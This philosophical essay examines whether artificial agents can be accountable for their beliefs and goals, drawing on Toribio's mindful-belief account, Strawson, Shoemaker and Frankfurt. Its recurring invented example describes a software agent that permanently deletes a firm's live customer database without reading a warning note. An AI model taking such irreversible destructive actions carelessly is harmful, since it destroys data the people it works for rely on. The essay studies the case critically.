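# Reflection and accountability: whether artificial agents can answer for their beliefs and goals

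## Three ways to assess a belief or a goal

An agent is accountable if it is properly open to demands, praise, blame or sanction for what it believes, wants or does. Normal adults are accountable in this sense, and most philosophers hold that animals and very young children are not. Artificial agents, meaning computer programs that take in information about their surroundings and act on it to reach a goal, are a newer and less settled case. They make mistakes, some of them serious, and people tend to describe these mistakes as they would a person's, saying that the program thought the file was a duplicate or was trying to save memory. How much of that vocabulary applies to a program is a question for both the philosophy of mind and ethics. Much of the argument concerns reflection, the ability to think about one's own beliefs and goals and decide whether to keep them.

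### States that are about something

Beliefs and goals are both about something, a feature philosophers call intentionality (the word has no special connection with doing things on purpose). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about, or to represent, things, properties and states of affairs, and credits Franz Brentano with bringing the idea into philosophy in the late nineteenth century. An intentional state is one that has this feature, and its content is what it represents or aims at, for example that the shop is closed. Different kinds of state can have the same content, as when a shopkeeper believes that the shop is closed and a rival wants it to be.

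The difference between the shopkeeper's state and the rival's is usually called direction of fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to match a desire. A goal is like a desire in this respect, because its holder acts to bring it about. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list and a detective who follows him, writing down what he buys. If both lists say "butter" but the man comes home with margarine, the man has made a mistake in his shopping and the detective has made one in the notes. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, retell the story while criticizing attempts to define belief and desire this way, but direction of fit is still adequate as a rough guide to the two kinds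 of state.

Second-order reflection is thinking about one's own beliefs or goals and whether to keep them. A shopkeeper's belief about her shop is a first-order state. She may also believe that this belief is based only on a sign she put up last week, and that is a second-order state because it is about another of her own states. Goals have the same two levels. For example, a smoker can want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it.

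### Correctness, rationality and fault

The mildest way to fault a belief is to call it false, which is a judgment about its correctness. A belief is correct if it is true and, by extension, a goal is correct if its holder achieves it. The extension is a little strained, because a false belief has something wrong with it, while a perfectly good goal may go unachieved through bad luck. We would expect this from the difference in direction of fit between beliefs and goals.

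Rationality is a separate matter of whether a state fits the evidence and the holder's other states. Somebody who sets out to catch the nine o'clock train while believing that no trains are running has a goal that fits badly with his beliefs, whether or not the train comes. Culpability concerns whether the holder is at fault for having the belief or goal.

A belief can easily pass one of these assessments and fail another. Luvisotto (2021), in *An aretaic account of responsibility for beliefs* ("aretaic" means concerned with virtue), collects cases from the literature. In one of them, someone has slipped a hallucinogenic drug into a man's drink. He sees a unicorn galloping towards him and, because his eyesight has always been reliable, believes that it is there. His belief is false, but nothing yet shows that he handled his evidence badly. Criticism becomes appropriate if he learns about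 the drug and still believes in the unicorn.

The case of Maud, from the philosopher Laurence BonJour, is the reverse. Maud has a reliable power of clairvoyance, which leads her to believe that the President is in New York. Her belief may well be true. But she has no evidence that she has this power, plenty of evidence that clairvoyance is impossible, and a television in front of her showing apparently live pictures of the President in Washington. She understands all of this and dismisses it, and many philosophers think she is blameworthy. Someone who believes that Auckland is the capital of New Zealand has a false belief that is also unjustified, since anyone who has glanced at a few maps has had a chance to correct it. Yet Luvisotto doubts that he deserves blame. Others might correct him and think a little less of his geography, but they would do no more than that.

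So a belief can fail any one of these tests without failing the others. A thing can also fall outside a test altogether, which is different from failing it. A thermometer on a kitchen wall reads 24 degrees because the sun is on it, though the room is at 18. The reading is wrong. Nobody would call it irrational, because the thermometer had no other evidence to weigh and no other states for the reading to clash with. (Whether even "wrong" is meant literally here depends on whether the reading has content of its own or only the content that people give it.)

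Suppose the family dog hears a key in the lock and runs to greet its owner, but the visitor is a neighbour with a spare key. On the ordinary view, the dog expected its owner. Its expectation was false but quite well supported, since the key had always meant the owner before. If the dog kept treating the neighbour as its owner despite the wrong scent, one could fairly say that it was using its evidence poorly. It still would not be at fault. People do scold dogs, but they do it to train them, and it would be odd to want an apology.

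An adult's belief can be assessed in all three ways. In one of Luvisotto's examples, somebody comes home, finds a beloved plant with a bent stalk, and concludes that a roommate damaged it. In fact, the wind had knocked the plant over, and the roommate had picked it up and closed the window. The belief is false, and the evidence for it was weak. The believer is also at fault for jumping to a conclusion without looking for soil on the floor or asking what had happened.

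### What it is to hold someone to account

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, the ability to cause outcomes does not explain why an adult can be responsible for them and a dog cannot. A young child can cause an outcome, and so can a person who flips a switch with no reason to expect the explosion that follows, but neither is necessarily to blame. An older tradition explained responsibility by the effects of blame. Moritz Schlick wrote in 1930 that the responsible party was simply the one on whom punishment or reward would work as a motive. Taken literally, that test seems to include many trainable animals. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace objected that later theories of this type leave out the attitude in blame, which is directed at a past wrong and the particular person who did it.

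Most recent work starts from that attitude and from *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture by the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962). Strawson drew attention to what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which are responses to the good or ill will others show us. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I will not resent it in the same way. Resentment expresses a demand for a certain degree of regard, and the accident shows no lack of regard.

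Strawson then separated two kinds of plea, which the philosopher Gary Watson later called excuses and exemptions. An excuse, such as "He didn't know" or "He was pushed", gives others reason not to resent this injury, but they may still demand regard from the person. An exemption, such as "He's only a child", places him outside that demand altogether, at least for now. Others then take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing him as someone to manage, treat or train. Strawson thought that one can fight or even negotiate with a person seen wholly in this way, but can only pretend to reason with him.

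Watson added a distinction that matters for borderline cases, between two "faces" of responsibility that he called attributability and accountability. *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs* (Luvisotto, 2023) uses his example of a friend who betrays her own ideals by choosing a dull, secure job over a riskier one that might have enriched her life. One may think that she acted in a cowardly way, and the cowardice is attributable to her because the choice shows what she values and where she stands. But she owes nobody an apology, and in many such cases the choice is nobody else's business. Accountability involves demands that others are entitled to make and adverse treatment if she fails to meet them, so it raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. As the philosopher Levy describes Watson's view, a person is accountable for an action if others can fairly impose sanctions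 for it.

David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that two notions, attributability and accountability, are too few, and added a third, answerability. Talbert's (2016) review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, sets out most clearly the capacities that each notion requires. Attributability concerns character and requires an agent with commitments or cares that can show in what it does. Answerability concerns judgment and requires an agent that can weigh reasons on both sides, so that one can sensibly ask why it did this instead of refraining. Accountability concerns regard for others and requires some capacity for empathy, because the anger it involves is a demand that the wrongdoer appreciate what he has done. On this account, a psychopath may deserve disdain for his cruelty and yet be the wrong target for that sort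 of anger. Talbert is not fully persuaded, because people are angry with the dead and with hardened criminals from whom they expect no acknowledgement. He suspects that one strand of blame does not depend on making anyone understand what they did.

Angela Smith rejects the three-way split. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), a reply to Shoemaker, she argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. An agent is responsible for whatever reflects her judgments about reasons, since it makes sense to ask her to justify it. This covers most beliefs, desires and emotions as well as actions, but not height or heartbeat. Someone who asks "Why are you so short?" may want an explanation but can hardly want a justification. Smith adds that the agent need not have consciously reflected on her reasons, as long as she had some and others can reasonably expect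 her to defend them.

Whether Shoemaker or Smith is right matters a good deal when the agent is not a normal adult. On Shoemaker's view, an agent may qualify for one kind of responsibility and lack the others, and a program could be such an agent. On Smith's view, the only test is whether a demand for justification makes sense.

### Why beliefs are harder than actions

Most of these ideas were developed by philosophers to assess actions, and are harder to apply to beliefs. The most obvious difficulty is that people lack the same control over what they believe. A person can decide to raise an arm, but nobody can decide to believe that Auckland is the capital of New Zealand, even for a reward of a hundred pounds. If blame is fair only where the person could have done otherwise by choosing to, it is hard to see how anyone is ever to blame for a belief.

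Luvisotto describes two common repairs in the literature. The first makes the control indirect. The believer cannot choose the conclusion but can choose to ask the roommate or check the floor for soil. The second makes it non-voluntary, so that a belief counts as under my control if I can revise it for reasons, even though this involves no act of will. However, indirect control seems to move the fault from the belief to an earlier failure to inquire, and non-voluntary control needs some account of why the ability to revise is enough for blame when the believer never chose anything. Smith's view avoids the problem because it does not require choice.

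Attributability is harder to apply to beliefs than to actions. What people choose to do shows what they value, because their reasons for acting come from the value they see in the action. But evidence supports a belief regardless of what the believer values. The soil on the floor supports the same conclusion for a kind roommate and a spiteful one, so it is not obvious how a belief could reveal anything about its holder's values. Luvisotto thinks it can, and a case in her earlier thesis suggests how. A parent still believes an aggressive son is innocent after a court has found him guilty. The belief is unsupported, but it may show love more than carelessness, and this affects what sort of criticism the parent deserves.

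Goals fall somewhere in between. People cannot want or believe things at will, but they can adopt an end or give one up. Watson considered adopted ends the clearest expression of who someone is, which raises the question of whether this is also true of a goal that someone else has assigned.

### A deleted database

In this invented case, a small firm uses a software agent, a program that takes instructions in ordinary English and carries them out on the firm's computers. An employee tells it to free some disk space. The agent finds a large folder with the word "test" in its name, assumes the database inside is a test copy, and deletes it. The database was live and held the firm's customer records. A colleague had left a note in the folder explaining this, but the agent relied on the folder's name and did not open the note.

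If the agent had a belief at all, it believed that this was a test copy, and that belief was false. It is less clear whether the belief was badly supported. The folder's name was evidence for it, and the agent had seen nothing that pointed the other way. But the deletion was permanent and the note was one step away, so a careful inquirer would have looked at it first. One might say that the belief fitted the evidence the agent had, but that the agent had gathered too little.

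The goal, by contrast, did very well by the test of correctness, since the disk now has plenty of free space. There is also nothing wrong with wanting free space as such. If the goal is open to criticism, it must be because the agent pursued it without giving any weight to what the firm would obviously want to keep, and the employee, not the agent, chose the goal.

As for fault, a human assistant who did the same thing would probably be reprimanded. He might say that he didn't know, and his manager might answer that he should have read the note. They would be arguing about whether he had an excuse, and both would assume that he can be at fault. It is unclear whether the program can be. Its not knowing may be an excuse of the same sort, or it may be irrelevant because the program, like the dog, is exempt.

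The philosopher Josefa Toribio argued in 2002 that praise and blame for a belief are appropriate only if one could reasonably have expected the believer to appraise it critically. She called such beliefs mindful and all others mindless. On a related view about goals, an agent is accountable for a want only if it can reflect on it and endorse or reject it. Some philosophers go further and deny that an unreflective system has beliefs at all, which would mean that the agent in the example made no mistake about the folder. Those who explain content by function or selection disagree, because on their theories a state can be false if it fails at the job that evolution, design or training shaped it to do, even if nothing reflects on it. Others say that the agent could have beliefs, and could be at fault for them if it responds to reasons. Interpretivists credit a system with whatever beliefs and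 goals best explain and predict its behaviour, so on their view the status of current AI systems depends largely on how they behave. Many lawyers and ethicists would hold a person or a firm accountable, whatever the program believed.

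## The argument that accountability needs a self-reflective believer

Josefa Toribio published two papers on belief and responsibility in 2002. In *Mindful Belief*, she argued that people and other animals both use information to guide what they do, but people can also care about whether their beliefs are justified, and only this makes it proper to hold anyone accountable for a belief. In *Semantic Responsibility*, Toribio (2002) gave the conditions for accountability in more detail. She developed them in response to the philosopher William Alston, who had argued in 1988 that people have too little control over their beliefs for duty and blame to explain when a belief is justified.

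### Alston's argument from control

Alston's target was the idea that a belief is justified if the person who holds it has done her duty as an inquirer, and so does not deserve blame for it. Toribio reconstructs his argument in four premises:

1. A person is justified in a belief only if she has met her intellectual responsibilities regarding it.
2. She can meet them only if the belief is under her voluntary control, direct or indirect.
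3. Nobody has direct voluntary control over any belief.
4. Nobody has indirect voluntary control over most of their beliefs.

It follows that people are not justified, in this sense, in most of what they believe. Alston thought this was plainly wrong and concluded that justification cannot be a matter of duty. Toribio points out that his conclusion also depends on an unstated premise that most of our beliefs are justified. She suspects he held it because most beliefs come from perception, which is usually reliable. She is willing to drop this premise and accept that most beliefs are not justified in the sense of fulfilling a duty.

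The second premise applies the principle that "ought" implies "can" to beliefs. Perrine says Alston's argument combines this principle with the claim that we do not control our beliefs. Together they imply that nobody ought, or ought not, to believe anything.

The third premise is the familiar one that nobody can believe something at will. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought this followed from the nature of belief. He argued that if I could acquire a belief at will, I would know that I could acquire it whether or not it was true, and then I could hardly regard it as a belief. Alston made the weaker claim that human psychology happens to work this way. Turri et al., in *Choosing and refusing*, explain his position by comparing belief with digestion. There might be creatures that can digest their food at will, but people cannot.

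The fourth premise is more open to dispute, because people can do things that affect what they believe. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), a handout for a Harvard seminar, reviews the possibilities Alston considered. People can look for more evidence or think for longer, but this makes no difference to ordinary beliefs from perception and memory. In harder cases it may make a difference, but then people control only whether they reach a view, not which view they reach. People can also try to acquire a particular belief over months by keeping company with believers and avoiding contrary evidence. Alston thought that such projects very rarely succeed. He allowed that people influence their beliefs by how they inquire, for example by training themselves to be more critical of gossip.

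The handout also raises a difficulty for the principle behind the second premise. Whatever makes it plausible that "ought" implies "can" makes it equally plausible that having a reason to do something implies being able to do it. If "can" means "can voluntarily" in both principles, nobody ever has a reason to believe anything. But soil on the floor is surely a reason to believe that a plant fell over. So either the principle is false for beliefs, or the relevant kind of ability is not voluntary control.

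Levy (2007), in *Doxastic responsibility*, treats the argument from control as powerful, and divides the replies into those that deny that responsibility for belief requires control and those that hold that people have some control over their beliefs. Feldman (2008), in *Modest deontologism in epistemology*, belongs with the first group. He accepts that people lack a kind of control over their beliefs that they have over ordinary actions, but argues that a central type of assessment applies to beliefs anyway. Nottelmann (2013) gives up the view that justification consists in fulfilling one's duties, but maintains that the problems with this view don't show that there are no duties regarding belief. Toribio similarly separates responsibility from justification, asking what makes a person answerable for a belief and leaving the theory of justification to others.

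### Whether control comes before responsibility

Alston understood control as free choice, so for him, controlling a belief meant freely choosing whether to hold it. Toribio observes that we often speak of control where nothing makes a choice, as when we say that the moon controls the tides or that a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. Choice becomes important only when we talk about responsibility, so she infers that Alston had the explanation backwards. In her view, we say that someone freely chose to do something because that person already meets other conditions for responsibility.

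Toribio takes the courts as a model. Before a court considers whether a defendant lacked control over what she did, the defendant must be someone it can properly judge. Toribio acknowledges that this echoes Strawson. In his terms, the question of exemption comes before the question of excuse, and a lack of control is an excuse.

The example supports less than she wants. If a court learns that somebody pushed the defendant's arm, it will acquit her, so control is still necessary for guilt even if the court considers it second. In another of her examples, a stranger has abandoned a child on our doorstep, and we are responsible for the child although we had no control over its arrival. But "responsible" here means that we have a duty to look after the child, while the sense that matters for blame is being at fault for the child's being there.

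But her position does not need a full reversal, because she also redefines control. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, she holds that someone "could have done otherwise" if they can learn from the outcome and act differently when a similar situation comes up. This ability does not require choice. A driver who misjudged a bend could have done otherwise, in Dennett's sense, if the scare will make him slow down next time, whether or not he was free to turn the wheel differently at that moment.

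### The two conditions

Toribio calls a person semantically responsible for a belief if she is a properly functioning cognitive system and one could reasonably have expected her to fulfil her intellectual obligations. These obligations are to appreciate what the belief commits her to and to be ready to give and consider reasons for it. For instance, someone who believes that the shop is closed is committed to the claim that going there for milk is pointless. A person can be semantically responsible for a belief without knowing whether it is true or having put it into words. Toribio deliberately leaves language out of the conditions, unlike the philosopher Robert Brandom, whose similar account makes it essential.

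The second condition concerns what one could have expected of the believer rather than what she did, so a person who ignores her obligations is still semantically responsible, in the way that leads to blame. A belief is mindful if the believer meets both conditions, and mindless if she functions properly but fails the second.

A belief that comes from a malfunction belongs to neither class. Toribio calls such beliefs pathological and gives the example of a person with senile dementia who falsely believes that her neighbour's dog is dangerous. Nobody blames a person for having such a belief.

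Toribio's next case, borrowed from Alston, is a college student who thinks that John Locke held everything to be a matter of opinion. Locke actually held that one's knowledge is restricted to one's ideas. Alston described the student as unable to follow abstract philosophy. Toribio replies that, in that case, the first condition fails and the student is not to blame. She remarks in a note that whether to call this a malfunction or just a difference depends on one's social and political tastes. That is awkward, because blame depends on this condition. But if the student is perfectly capable of understanding Locke and did not bother to read carefully, he should have known better. His belief is then mindful, and the error is his fault.

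Reasons could have changed the lazy student's mind, but not the incapable student's. Toribio calls this capacity tuneability by reasons. A few electric shocks, she says, might teach either student to stop asserting the wrong view of Locke, and drugs or hypnosis can also alter beliefs, but none of these would make either student understand why the view is wrong. A student who understands the reason can explain it to someone else and may recognise the same mistake in another philosopher's work.

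### Noticing when to reflect

Toribio requires that people be able to tell when a belief needs a second look, not that they review all of their beliefs all of the time, which nobody can do. If they had to work this out by reasoning, something would have to prompt that reasoning, and if the prompt were more reasoning, it would need a prompt of its own, and so on without end. Toribio concludes that some situations must simply strike a person as calling for thought, much as a wrong note strikes a musician. She calls this skill critical pop-out. It comes from training and works automatically, at what philosophers call the sub-personal level, which means that it happens in a person's brain, whereas the reflection that follows is something the person does.

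The skill explains Toribio's verdict on a mistaken belief. Someone walks out of her front door, sees three steps where there are four, and falls on the last one. Her eyes and brain are working properly, but something about the scene has misled her. Toribio classes her belief as mindless, rather than as one that met all her intellectual obligations. No one could have asked more of her, but the obligations did not apply because nothing about the steps stood out as needing a check.

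The argument depends heavily on pop-out here. If a friend on the pavement had shouted that there were four steps, the walker would have believed him at once. Her belief was therefore tuneable in the ordinary sense, since reasons could easily correct it, but nothing had prompted her to question it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and a person who has measured them still sees one as longer. Toribio thinks that this person mindfully believes that the lines are equal and mindlessly believes that they are not, and no argument will remove the second belief. Mindless beliefs therefore include some that reasons would change if the question ever arose and others that reasons cannot change. It is much easier to see why the second kind should be beyond criticism.

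The regress argument is sound, but it does not show that the prompt has to be a skill. An alarm that went off every ten minutes would also stop the regress, and so would a colleague who asked, "Are you sure?" These are poor substitutes because the alarm would mostly go off at the wrong times and the colleague may not be there. We can expect people to appraise their beliefs when it matters only if they have a fairly reliable way of recognizing those occasions. This is a good, separate argument for pop-out, but it makes the skill a matter of degree. Experienced doctors notice suspicious symptoms that first-year students miss, so we can presumably expect more of the doctors.

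### Mindful beliefs need not be conscious ones

Toribio's distinction between mindful and mindless beliefs is different from the distinction between conscious and background beliefs. A man may consciously hold a belief, and even say it aloud, while having no disposition to question it. If he would need further learning before it could strike him as doubtful, the belief is mindless.

A belief can also be mindful even if the believer has never consciously considered it. Dennett described a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early. Someone might say that it "thinks it should get its queen out early", though no line of the program states this. The belief, if it is one, is tacit, meaning that it shows only in the pattern of play. Toribio imagines an expert human player who has the same habit but has never remarked on it. If she began to lose games, she could notice the habit and ask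 whether it was sensible. Her belief is mindful even before she does this, because mindfulness requires only the disposition to notice and examine a belief.

### The argument in steps

Toribio does not set out her argument for accountability as a list, but it comes to roughly this:

1. To hold someone accountable for a belief is to expect her to answer for it and to blame her if she should have known better.
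2. This is proper only if one could reasonably have expected her to appraise the belief critically.
3. One can expect that only of a properly functioning believer who is able to change the belief for reasons and to notice when it needs appraisal.
4. Appraising one's own belief is second-order reflection.
5. So accountability for a belief is proper only if the believer is capable of second-order reflection.

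The first premise is more or less true by definition, but it limits what the conclusion can show. Luvisotto argues that people often criticise someone for a belief without holding her to a norm she has broken, as with the parent who goes on believing in a guilty son. This kind of criticism belongs to attributability, and Toribio's argument does not rule it out for a believer who fails its conditions.

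The second premise is that it seems unfair to blame a person for not making a check that nobody could have expected of her. Smith's test of whether a demand for justification makes sense is close to this premise. Neither Smith nor Toribio requires the agent to have actually reflected, and Toribio thinks the lazy student is to blame because he did not.

A case of Alston's casts some doubt on this premise. A professor accepts a colleague's opinion of a job candidate without asking whether the colleague, Broom, is trustworthy in such matters. Broom is trustworthy, but the available evidence suggests the opposite, so a conscientious professor would have distrusted Broom and missed the truth. Alston thought the professor was justified in his belief, while Toribio thinks he deserves blame for it, even though it is true, because he could have been expected to check. She is surely right that he was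 careless, but it is less clear that he is to blame for the belief itself rather than for failing to ask about Broom. The same difficulty faces anyone who tries to defend blame for beliefs by appealing to indirect control.

The third premise may be too strong in requiring that the believer notice for herself. Suppose a man never questions anything unprompted but has always responded well when someone else raised a doubt. We could not expect him to doubt a belief when he first forms it, and it might be unfair to blame him for forming it. But if a friend gave him a good reason to think he was wrong and he shrugged it off, he would seem as much at fault as anyone. So pop-out may be necessary for accountability only when nobody has challenged the belief.

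The argument is most vulnerable at the fourth premise. A woman who finds her plant with a bent stalk, and looks for soil on the floor before accusing her roommate, is thinking about the plant and the floor, and need not think about her own belief. If that is enough for critical appraisal, then a believer could be open to reasons, and perhaps accountable, without second-order reflection, as the philosopher Hilary Kornblith and other critics of reflection maintain. Toribio could answer that someone who looks for soil is already treating her first idea as possibly mistaken, and that a creature with no grasp of its own beliefs could not do this. But a dog that hears a familiar step and then sniffs the visitor also seems to be checking, and few people would credit it with thoughts about its beliefs. Toribio needs a reason to count the woman's checking as reflection but not the dog's. Her best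 candidate is that the woman could say, or at least appreciate, why the soil matters.

The philosopher John McDowell and others have suggested that someone who reflects and follows the norms of thought is thereby free in what she believes. In *Free Believers*, Engel argues that this is a mistake, though he adds that people may still be responsible for their beliefs. His criticism does not affect Toribio's argument, because she uses reflection to explain why it is reasonable to demand reasons from a believer, not to show that the believer is free.

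### One kind of belief or two

Toribio regards mindful and mindless beliefs as distinct kinds of mental state because they play such different roles in thought. Her own examples suggest a more modest difference. She describes people who never seem to see that the rubbish bag is full, and so never come to believe that it needs taking out. A training programme could teach them to notice. Toribio says that in one sense the content of what they see would be the same before and after, since they could always see the bag. The training adds the skill of noticing and a link from the sight of the bag to the thought that somebody should act. If learning can turn a mindless belief into a mindful one while its content stays the same, the two seem to be one kind of state, with something added in the mindful case.

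Thompson warns in *Believe It or Not* that once we admit one new class of belief-like state because it behaves unusually, we will find equally compelling reasons to admit many more. He would rather explain such states using belief and the other familiar categories. A critic of Toribio could apply this argument to the two sorts of mindless belief, since the belief about the steps and the persistent appearance of the lines differ from each other about as much as either differs from a mindful belief.

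Another objection is that responsiveness to evidence cannot mark off a special class of beliefs if every belief has it. Helton's *The Revisability View of Belief* discusses the widely held claim that a state has to respond to evidence in some way to be a belief at all. If this is right, the person who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines does not believe that one is longer. It only looks longer to her. Her belief about the steps would still qualify, because she would have revised it on hearing a warning.

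Perhaps it is wrong to sort beliefs at all. *The Metaphysics of Responsible Believing* argues that philosophers tend to treat beliefs as particular things inside a person, with their own causes and effects, and so overlook the believer. One might instead say that accountability belongs to believers, only some of whom have the required capacities. This fits how we exempt dogs and small children, but it does not quite fit Toribio's cases, in which the same adult is accountable for her view of Locke but not for her belief about the steps. It might be better to say that a person's capacity for critical appraisal extends to only some of her beliefs.

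If there were a single kind of belief with an added capacity, the argument for accountability would be no weaker, because a creature without the capacity would still have nothing to answer for. But this would weaken Toribio's further claim that theories which explain content by function can account for mindless error but not culpable error. The gap might then be in their account of the capacity, not in their account of belief.

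### What we could expect of an isolated community

Toribio discusses another case from Alston, about an isolated tribe whose members have no evidence except what their traditions supply. They meet all of their community's intellectual standards and still end up with many false beliefs. Toribio says that whether they are to blame depends on how we read "could" in the second condition. If we mean what one could have expected of them given their upbringing and surroundings, we would expect them to accept the traditions. Their social environment has misled them, as the steps misled the walker, and their beliefs are mindless. If we mean a standard of inquiry that any human being should meet, whatever the circumstances, then they have failed to meet it, their beliefs are mindful, and they are fully open to blame.

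She declines to choose between these readings. People do go back and forth over such cases, and she considers preserving that ambiguity a virtue of her account. That may be reasonable for a description of how we talk, but it is a serious gap in a test for accountability, because the test doesn't settle the cases where people disagree.

The gap is smaller if we separate rationality from culpability. It is sensible to judge a belief by a demanding standard that ignores the believer's circumstances. The tribe's beliefs are poorly supported by that standard, and it would be patronising to pretend otherwise. But when we blame a person, what we can reasonably expect of her must depend on what she had a chance to learn. So we can use the unrestricted "could" to judge the beliefs and the restricted "could" to judge whether the believer is at fault for them. The restricted reading excuses only people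 who had no opportunity to do better. Toribio might still object that this lets people off too easily, since anyone can plead a bad upbringing, but most people who do so had plenty of opportunity to do better.

### Whether a failure to notice can be a fault

If pop-out is automatic, it is hard to see how anyone could be at fault when it does not occur. Toribio gives two answers that are hard to reconcile. She says the walker who fell is not responsible, because the steps did not strike the walker as needing attention. Yet she also says that people can and should learn to look for signs of boredom in the faces of their students and lovers, and are therefore responsible for some of what they fail to see there. Likewise, if we could reasonably expect people to become better at spotting full rubbish bags, the beliefs they form about the kitchen are already mindful. But when she separates mindful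 beliefs from conscious ones, she says that a belief is mindless if its holder would need further learning before it could strike him as doubtful. The person who overlooks the rubbish does need further learning, so by that test he is not responsible.

One possible answer is that the fault lies in earlier conduct. The man in the kitchen has had years to learn, and probably several invitations to do so, but did not take them up. The walker had no similar history of ignoring her steps. The Teagle Foundation's *Responsible Believing* (2008) gives a related account, in which people own their beliefs and we blame them when they do not exercise the competence that helps them believe as they should. That account covers a person who has the skill and does not use it, but it does not obviously cover someone who never acquired the skill, unless acquiring it was also up to him.

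Toribio later gave pop-out a larger role. *Curriculum Vitae* (Toribio Mateas, 2025) lists a 2004 talk on "the importance of popping out" and a 2016 talk called "The judging skill". *Experiencing, judging, believing*, a short account of Toribio's research, describes judging, the act of making up one's mind that something is so, as a mental action that is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Others had called it non-voluntary because it depends on evidence and not on the will. Toribio adds that judging partly consists in exercising pop-out, whose workings the person usually cannot see.

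Her account has rivals that treat judging as closer to ordinary action. *How to Judge Intentionally* argues that we can intentionally judge whether something is so, but not that it is so. A detective can set out to settle whether the butler did it without setting out to find him guilty. According to *Judging and the Scope of Mental Agency*, we cannot judge at will because we experience our judgments as responses to evidence, but judging may still be something we do indirectly, as one breaks a window by throwing a stone. Toribio is interested in people who never ask the question in the first place, and neither proposal covers them in much detail.

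Toribio later argues that such a person is open to assessment. In her view, what we notice and overlook shows what sort of thinkers we are, even though education, upbringing and friendships have largely shaped these habits. She says pop-out is part of our agency because people do in fact hold us responsible for it. That practice is not enough to establish her point, since people also scold their dogs. It shows that we treat failures to notice as faults, but not whether we are right to do so.

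Under Luvisotto's distinction, the claim that our habits of attention show who we are is a claim about attributability. A man who never notices that his wife is exhausted reveals something about himself, and she may think less of him for it. But whether she is entitled to demand better depends on whether he could have learned to notice. Buckley, in *On the Relevance of Self-Disclosure for Epistemic Responsibility*, argues that accounts on which blame requires a belief to reveal something objectionable in the believer neglect central parts of our practice. If he is right, a person can be blamed for a lapse that reveals nothing objectionable about them, and Toribio would do better to rest her case on what the person could have learned. The failure of pop-out is then a fault when the person had a fair chance to acquire the skill, or already had it and let it lapse.

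### The deleted database again

Toribio's papers do not discuss software agents, but her conditions apply fairly directly to the agent that deleted the firm's customer records. If the program was running as its makers intended, the agent meets the first condition, provided that those intentions can settle what counts as proper functioning for a program. If a fault in the code had garbled the folder's name, the resulting belief would be more like the dementia patient's.

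The second condition requires the agent to be tuneable by reasons. Suppose the employee had told it before the deletion that the folder might hold live data. If the agent then opened the note and stopped relying on folder names elsewhere on the disk, it would be doing what Toribio expects of the student. But tuneability in her sense also concerns future behaviour, so it matters what the agent does on the next job. If it starts each job without remembering what it was told on the last, it has not learned in the sense she borrows from Dennett, even if it responded sensibly at the time. Its makers could retrain it to pause before permanent deletions. Whether that resembles teaching or electric shocks would depend on whether the agent learned the reason for pausing or only the habit.

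The agent must also be able to notice on its own that it should stop. This case differs from the fall on the steps because the folder contained a note and the deletion was permanent, and a competent human assistant would have found both facts hard to ignore. If the agent regularly reads such notes before deleting anything but failed to do so this time, it is roughly like the student who could have read Locke properly. If nothing in its training equipped it to treat a permanent deletion as special, its belief was mindless on the restricted reading of "could". The manager may reply that anything with access to live files ought to check them first. That is a fair standard for the work, and the agent fell short of it, but this does not show that the agent was at fault, just as falling short of the unrestricted standard did not show that the tribe was.

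Testing is needed to determine which of these descriptions fits a real agent. An apology afterward would be weak evidence that the program could have noticed the problem beforehand, because a program that could not have noticed it might still apologize whenever a user complains.

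## Reflection on goals and desires

Toribio's argument is about beliefs, but philosophers have similarly claimed that an agent is accountable for wanting something only if it can consider that want and endorse or reject it. A dog that steals a sausage wants it as much as a human thief would, but the dog cannot ask itself whether to keep stealing. The best-known account of this difference is Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which is reprinted in Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982).

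### Orders of desire

A person may have many first-order desires at once, including unconscious and conflicting ones. Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that moves them to act. His example of a second-order desire is a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he has no wish to take it and might sensibly arrange things so that he can't.

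The doctor does not want the craving to become his will. Someone who wants a particular desire to move him to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. For instance, a man may want his desire to concentrate on his work to determine what he does. He must already have some desire to concentrate, whereas the doctor need not have any desire for the drug.

Frankfurt considers second-order volitions essential to being a person. He calls a creature with desires but no second-order volitions a wanton, and his examples are animals, very young children and perhaps some adults. A wanton does not care which of its desires moves it, though Frankfurt allows that it can reason very well about how to get what it wants. One objection, in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that this use of "person" seems a bit stipulative, since we would surely still call an adult without such volitions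 a person. The objection is fair, but whether such an adult can answer for what he wants matters more for accountability than whether we call him a person.

Frankfurt compares three addicts whose craving is so strong that each will take the drug whatever happens. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. When he takes the drug, he can say that the craving moved him against his will. The wanton addict may feel the same conflict, but he has no preference about which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving faded he would try to revive it.

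The willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him even if he wanted it not to. But he wants it to move him, so Frankfurt thinks he may be morally responsible for taking the drug. Frankfurt says that a responsible person must have acted of his own free will, which he explains as having the will he wants. A wanton never has the will it wants, since it has no wants about its will. This suggests that the wanton is blameless, though Frankfurt does not say so outright.

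### Asking whether a desire is a reason

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that all animals attend to the world and act on their desires, but only people can also attend to a desire and must then decide whether it is a reason to act. She says the same about belief, since a person inclined to believe what she sees can ask whether seeing it is a reason to believe it. If Korsgaard is right, accountability for beliefs and for goals has a common source. Frankfurt (2005) similarly describes people detaching themselves from what is going on in their minds, observing it, and approving or disapproving.

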